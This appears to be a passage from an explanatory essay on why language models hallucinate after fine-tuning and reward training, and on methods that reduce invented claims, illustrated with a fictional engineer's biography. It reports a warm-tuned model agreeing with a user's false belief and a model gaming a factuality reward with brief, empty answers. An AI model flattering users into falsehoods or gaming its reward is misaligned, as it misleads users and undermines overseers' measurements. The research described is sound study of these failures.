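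The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11 percentage points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees. This resembles coherence pressure, because the reply is consistent with a falsehood already in the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest a social explanation: people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to avoid disagreement. Consistency can't explain why errors also rose when the user stated no false belief.

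Warmth differs from confidence, and a curt answer can sound more certain than a kind one. The questions were also short, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warm model would invent more details in a biography.

### Example answers with unfamiliar facts

People or other models write the example answers for fine-tuning, and these may contain facts that the model never learned. For instance, an example might correctly explain why a little-known engineer changed jobs. A model with no record of the explanation can't trace it to a source, and might learn only that a life story should include a reason for such a change. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach models to hallucinate.

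In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times, with varying examples and some random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

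The model learned the unknown facts slowly. As it did so, it got worse at other questions, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has fitted. If half the facts in the set are known and half are unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half, and falls to 36.4% when it has fitted both halves.

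The damage extended to facts that the model had reliably recalled. After long training on only unknown facts, it correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions it had previously got right every time with greedy decoding, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on facts it knew well. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had fitted few of the unknown facts by then. At that point, even the model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6%.

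Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar drop of about 15 points in newer small models. To find the cause, they taught a model which countries 10,000 invented locations were in. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the locations had city-like names such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 when they had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million locations, the drop was 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes. If training on unknown facts taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, names and codes should have caused similar drops.

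The new facts seem to have disturbed stored facts about things with similar names. This kind of forgetting has little to do with fluency or stories. But Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model already knew. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, such as why Lind left Halden. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an analysis in which Kang and colleagues concluded that models answer such questions by imitating how their fine-tuning examples answered unfamiliar questions. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model forget some facts and also teach it to invent others.

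### Rewarding falsehoods by accident

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. A model might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take that back, and correctly answer "Mount Everest". The reward then makes the model more likely to write the whole text, including the part about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether such falsehoods stick. They trained six open models on trivia and on questions about articles and stories. From reasoning that had led to a correct answer, they extracted false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood among the options. They gave these questions to copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The memorisation score is

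average recall of the falsehood after the reward − recall just before it

Recall is the percentage of questions on which the model picks its own falsehood. The score averaged 4.83 points for falsehoods in rewarded reasoning and 0.17 for falsehoods about questions outside the training set. It was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the falsehood. The effect was larger for hard questions, perhaps because the training method rewards a correct attempt more when most attempts fail.

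The models also became less willing to abstain. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above", the models picked it 7.23 points less often after training with the reward than before.

These effects on a multiple-choice test are modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a falsehood from a list won't necessarily write it unprompted. However, the probability of generating the rewarded falsehoods also rose sharply after the update. A closer comparison would use falsehoods from unrewarded answers to the same questions, because the two groups in the main test differed in subject as well as in reward.

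The same thing could happen with a biography. If a grader checked only Lind's dates, a reward for getting them right would also make the model more likely to include the quarrel. This could happen without anyone preferring the version with the quarrel, as long as the grader overlooked it, as Hosking's crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive texts.

### Newer models that err less

Developers mostly report that newer chatbots are more accurate, which suggests that training for fluent answers doesn't always reduce accuracy. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o. Aigazine reports the figures for the next versions, from OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The latest pair comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Each row of the table uses a different test, so the rates are comparable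 only within a row.

| What OpenAI measured | Results, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | GPT-4o 12.9%, GPT-5 9.6% |
| Incorrect claims, reasoning versions | GPT-5 1.1%, GPT-5.1 1.5%, GPT-5.2 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error, reasoning versions | GPT-5 7.3%, GPT-5.1 8.8%, GPT-5.2 5.8% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, GPT-6 Astra 4.2% |

The rates trend downward, except for a rise at GPT-5.1. The two rates in the last row need some care because OpenAI changed them to 9.4% and 2% on launch day and later changed them back, as Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card did not give the number of test items. Astra's rate was far below Sol's in every version, but outsiders can't tell what kind of error the benchmark counts.

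In the system card's test on conversations with reported errors, Astra made fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported one. The test puts earlier models at a disadvantage because it includes only conversations in which one of them had failed. The improvement was greatest when Astra did little reasoning, so longer reasoning can't explain all of it.

These models differed in much besides their rewards, including their training data and their use of reasoning and search. Search alone removed most of o3's errors in biographies. Developers now also train for honesty directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty and fewer hallucinations among the core aims of the model's training. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Such results show that developers can improve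 accuracy along with other abilities, but they don't show the effect of rewarding fluency by itself, because accuracy might have risen further without that reward.

New models do not always write better. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers complained of confusing responses after the release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. A Chinese technology outlet, 极客公园 (2026), in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, reported that developers who tried the model found it poor at communicating and more prone to hallucination. These are impressions, and no controlled test supports them. If they are right, clarity and accuracy both got worse, so there was no trade-off between them. Among the AI-written research papers that Miyai and colleagues studied, presentation and errors were almost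 unrelated.

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which preference training made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues is more informative than the trend because it compares versions of one model. They fine-tuned the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses. One version used ordinary fine-tuning. Another added self-distillation, a penalty for drifting too far from the probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. A third updated only the attention layers. They used a larger model to rate the answers, and short questions to test facts that the original model could recall.

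| Version | Answers that the judge preferred | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the answers more popular but the model slightly less accurate. The other two methods improved both, so answers could become more popular without a loss of accuracy. However, the two columns come from different points in training, and the factual test again covered only what the model already knew, so a model could pass it and still invent a reason for Lind's departure.

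### Has anyone tested a reward for coherence?

The best-controlled experiments each changed something other than coherence. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the warmth of the example answers, Gekhman and colleagues changed the share of unfamiliar facts, and Atmakuru and Goyal compared rewarded and unrewarded falsehoods. In all three, training made models less accurate or more likely to stick to a falsehood. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the texts and showed that raters miss errors in confident ones, but they did not train a model on those ratings. The links between assertiveness and quality, and between newer models and fewer errors, are correlations.

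Even the ratings don't measure coherence. Hosking's ten types of error include contradictions and irrelevance, but not a missing cause or an abrupt jump between events. A rater who disliked a life story because it never explained Lind's departure would have had no error type to mark.

Researchers could begin with the reward model, the program that stands in for human raters during preference training. It gives every text a score, so they could compare four versions of Lind's life story that differ in one phrase of about the same length and confidence:

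- She left "after a quarrel with the management", an invented reason.
- She left "with a prize for her engine designs", an invented detail that explains nothing.
- She left "at the end of her eleventh year there", a true detail.
- She left "for reasons that are not recorded".

If the quarrel scored higher than the prize across many such stories, the reward model would be favouring the connection and not only the extra detail. If the two scored the same and both scored higher than the admission, it would be favouring detail of any kind.

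The next step would be to train two copies of one model, the first with the original scores and the second with scores corrected so that an invented reason scores no higher than an invented prize. If the second copy invented fewer reasons but just as many prizes, the reward for coherence would have caused the difference.

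## Can models learn to leave a gap instead of filling it?

A model that never learned why Marta Lind left Halden can still write about her departure without presenting an invented quarrel as fact.

| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Leave the reason out | "Lind left Halden in 1991 and founded another firm in 1993." |
| State a doubt | "Lind left Halden in 1991, possibly after a quarrel." |
| Say something vaguer | "Lind left Halden in 1991 because of circumstances at the firm." |
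| Admit the gap | "Lind left Halden in 1991. I don't know why." |

Leaving the reason out is safest, and the sentence still reads well. Expressing doubt about the quarrel still leaves it in the text, and the vaguer sentence still makes a claim about the cause. Even "for reasons that are not recorded" could be false, because a letter in some archive might give the reason. Researchers have tried to produce these behaviours by training models, filtering their answers and having them revise their drafts.

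### Ranking answers by accuracy

Early training methods used pairs of answers to the same question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe FactTune, the method of Tian and colleagues (2023), which scores a model's own answers with FActScore and treats the more accurate one as the better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the model to reduce

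−log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier probabilities. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

FLAME (2024) also changed the fine-tuning that comes before this step. For factual questions, the model learned from its own answers, because human answers might contain facts it had never learned. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, its biographies scored 54.2 for accuracy, above the published 47.9. But a judge model preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained version only 37.7% of the time, compared with a published 51.2%. The replication was not exact, because they had to replace some unreleased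 parts and a judge model that had been retired.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a similar drawback with their DPO model. They paired answers of similar length so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less. Its average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and it made slightly more supported claims. But a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

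### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

In the reinforcement learning used here, a model writes several answers to each prompt and becomes more likely to write those that receive an above-average reward. If the reward is factual precision, one safe sentence about Lind scores as high as fifty true claims. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that a small model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps when the reward measured only factual support.

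Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward with three terms. With S supported and N unsupported claims, it is

S / (S + N + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of the judge's preference.

The extra 1 in the first term already discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is true scores 1/2, while one with 20 true claims out of 20 scores 20/21. This may be why the number of supported claims rose in the experiment even when precision was the only term. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks.

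| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

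Adding detail without relevance gave the highest precision but the least popular answers, because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then filled out the answer with many correct facts about immigration law.

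The relevance term largely fixed this problem, but it could also discourage a model from deleting an invented reason. Suppose a biography of Lind has 17 supported and 3 unsupported claims, one of which is the quarrel. Deleting the quarrel raises the first term from 17/21 to 17/20, a gain of 0.04. If the judge then found the story incomplete and stopped preferring it, the answer would lose 0.1, the value of μ in these experiments. Nobody has tested whether the judge behaves this way.

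### All-or-nothing rewards

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with documents from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model discourages very short answers. When they made this penalty too weak, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers.

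With the right penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote biographies with an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were incorrect. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges general helpfulness, fell slightly from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training with VeriScore as the reward lowered it to 42.2.

The model also learned to decline short questions, including 55.2% of those in PopQA, a question set on popular and less popular subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When instructed to give its best guess, it did as well as before, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer.

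This reward penalises only contradictions, so it gives a model little reason to omit an invented motive. Suppose Lind's biography has four claims, each with an independent 95% chance of passing. The expected reward is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. Adding a date with a 50% chance of passing halves it, but adding a quarrel with a 97% chance, because the web is unlikely to contradict it, lowers the reward only to 0.79. The model may have learned a broader caution, since the evaluation of the biographies required claims to be supported, not just uncontradicted. But the researchers didn't report separate results for motives.

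### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five methods, including FLAME and the three-term reward. None improved it substantially. The original model's precision on biographies was 35.1%, compared with 33.8% after training with FLAME and 34.2% with the three-term reward. A method called FAITH reached 37.4%, but its answers contained less than one claim on average.

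The comparison is a reason for caution about the published gains but does not refute them, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and with smaller budgets than the original researchers. For the three-term reward, they used about a tenth of the published training. The model trained with that reward included true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, even though the reward had a term for relevance.

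*Only Say What You Know* separately tests the all-or-nothing reward. Training with this reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score on five benchmarks from 61.5 to 68.1 but left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged, at 65.8 compared with 65.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains in precision for that Qwen model. The two studies used different prompts and measures, but the result suggests that the method's success depends heavily on the details of training.

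### Marking doubtful steps before answering

*Only Say What You Know* also introduces a method that separates what a model considers from what it puts in the answer. The model reasons as usual but labels each step as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable ones. To create training examples, the researchers checked each step's claims against the web and labelled the step according to the share of its claims that had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer to remove or tone down anything that came from an unreliable step.

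The method, which leaves out the doubtful parts of a long answer, raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 score from 65.6 to 69.1 and its biography score from 39.9 to 49.7. Training the same model to refuse whole questions when it was likely to be wrong lowered the average to 30.2.

With the full method, answers from three Qwen models were 56–63% shorter, though the reasoning before them shrank much less. The labels seem to affect what the model writes. Answers grew longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse.

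The trained models also did better in most comparisons of fluency and coherence on a set of chatbot questions. This is encouraging because deleting material could have left the answers disjointed. But each reasoning step gets a single label. A step with three correct dates and an invented reason could still count as reliable, depending on the threshold, because three of its four claims are supported.

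### Saying how sure the model is

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to include its confidence in the text, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A model is calibrated if claims it makes with 30% confidence are right about 30% of the time. The training had two stages:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on each subject. Another model summarised them in a single paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and the first model learned to write such summaries.
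2. A reader, simulated by a program, used the model's text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

This reward is highest on average when the text conveys how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one has a 60% chance of being right. If the text leads the reader to a probability of 60%, the expected reward is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or −0.67. If it leads the reader to 90%, the expected reward falls to −0.98.

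The trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for accuracy, and it was about as accurate or more so. This also held for biographies, which were not part of its training. Band and colleagues suggest that some of the accuracy gain on biographies came from the model making less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

In one example, the model gave 75% confidence that Rory Byrne had been chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It then described his profound impact on the cars as certain, and ended by stating without a hedge that his designs had helped teams succeed. The causal claim was therefore one of the least hedged in the text, even though the model had expressed doubt about the jobs. This is a single example and can't establish a pattern.

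The first training stage treats agreement between drafts as a sign of confidence, so it could make an invented quarrel sound well founded. The second stage could correct this, but Band and colleagues trained on trivia questions with known answers, not on people's motives. Readers may also misjudge verbal expressions of doubt. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) notes that these expressions are coarse and that people in different fields and cultures interpret them differently.

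*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes an uncertain claim less specific instead of adding a hedge. This suits dates well, since "in the early 1990s" is still useful when the model is unsure of 1991. Motives are harder to generalise, because "after a disagreement" may be just as false as "after a quarrel", and "for some reason" gives no information.

### Deleting claims below a threshold

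Filtering removes doubtful claims from a model's finished answer without changing the model. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, devised a way to choose how many claims to remove. A user picks an error rate α, and the method aims for at least a fraction 1 − α of the filtered answers to contain no false claims.

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
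2. Each claim gets a score, for example from how many of five alternative answers support it.
3. People check a set of n other answers, called the calibration set. For each one, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
4. The program sorts these n thresholds and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. It deletes every claim in the new answer that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 turns the rest into prose.

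Suppose there are nine calibration biographies, with thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.85. The program takes the eighth threshold, 0.65, for α = 0.2 and the ninth, 0.85, for α = 0.1.

| Claim about Lind | Score | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She left Halden in 1991 | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| She founded another firm in 1993 | 0.92 | Kept | Kept |
| She quarrelled with the management (invented) | 0.70 | Kept | Deleted |
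| She won an engineering prize (invented) | 0.30 | Deleted | Deleted |

The guarantee works because Lind's biography also has a lowest safe threshold, though nobody knows it. If her biography comes from the same kind of source as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among theirs, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine. With α = 0.2, the quarrel stays in the biography in this example, but the guarantee still holds because it allows up to one biography in five to contain a false claim.

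Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Before filtering, fewer than a third of its biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

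The guarantee is an average over many answers, so it could hold overall while failing badly for answers about obscure people. It may also fail if the new questions differ from those in the calibration set. It assumes that GPT-4 adds nothing when it turns the remaining claims back into prose. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use only the supplied facts and, for the Google questions, explicitly prohibited it from adding reasoning to join them. If GPT-4 wrote that Lind left "because" of some other true event, the guarantee wouldn't cover that causal claim.

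### When later claims depend on a deleted one

Deleting claims separately can also break an argument. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example in which GPT-4 has to find two missing coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line. Its solution began as follows:

1. The slope of the line is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
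3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Therefore p = 8.

All four steps are correct, but GPT-4 made a mistake later, when it solved for q. The claim-by-claim filter removed that mistake and also step 2, which had a low score. Step 3 then referred to an expression the reader had never seen, so the argument no longer made sense even though every remaining claim was true.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues call an answer coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. For each possible threshold, the method removes the low-scoring claims and any claims that depend on them. It chooses the threshold from a calibration set as before, but now requires the remaining answer to be coherently factual.

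On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual, and the method kept close to 80% of the claims. When the researchers gave filtered solutions back to the model to fill in the blanks, the error rate at α = 0.05 fell from 28% to 10% with the graph method, but only to 26% with the claim-by-claim filter. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same theorem to scientific text that a model corrects itself.

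A gap in a mathematical argument can often be filled by working from the remaining steps, but Lind's dates aren't enough to work out why she left. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, they got nonsensical results with circular dependencies, and concluded that biographies have no inherent directed structure. Many facts in a biography don't depend on one another, but some invented details do. If a model invents a quarrel and then what it was about, deleting the quarrel should remove its subject too. A graph limited to such links might be more useful than one meant to connect every claim.

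### Checking and rewriting a draft

In chain-of-verification, a model writes a draft, writes questions about its claims, answers them and revises the text. This can help when the model has the right information but didn't use it, as when GPT-4 rejected most of its own false factors in a separate conversation. It is less promising when the model lacks the information. Huang points out that the checks rely on the same model's knowledge, so a model that invented Lind's quarrel might invent it again when asked why she left.

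Other systems look for outside evidence. RARR searches for passages about each claim and revises claims that conflict with them, but Huang warns that a supported edit can still change the text's intended meaning. An edit could also create a false connection. Suppose a search finds that Halden rejected one of Lind's designs. A reviser might then replace "after a quarrel" with "after the management rejected her design". The rejection would be real, but the sentence would still suggest, without support, that she left because of it.

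*FactCorrector* (2026) revises long answers using a graph of claims and evidence. It draws on FactReasoner to assess them, so, like FactReasoner, it could miss a false connection between two true events.

The best available figure on what rewriting adds comes from *Only Say What You Know*. The researchers used GPT-5 to check 1,000 of the rewritten training answers and found that 4% contained something the original reasoning and answer did not fully support. That rate is low, but GPT-5 was checking its own rewrites, and the researchers didn't count how many of the additions were causes, motives or other connections.

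### Connected prose without invented reasons

None of these experiments shows that a model can write a connected life story and reliably leave unknown motives unstated. Chen, Asai and colleagues came close to showing that a model can leave out doubtful claims without becoming less helpful, but their reward has little effect on invented details that nobody can contradict. *Only Say What You Know* is more promising for motives because its labels depend on evidence for a claim and its answers did well on coherence, but its scores don't separate motives from other kinds of claims.

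Prose can flow without giving a motive for every event. After filtering, one of Mohri and Hashimoto's biographies still moved smoothly from a Canadian journalist's newspaper work to his books and his teaching, using phrases such as "in addition to his journalism career". Lind's life story could use dates to connect events in the same way: "Lind left Halden in 1991. Two years later, she founded another firm." The dates are enough to link the two events, and the reader can see that the text gives no reason.
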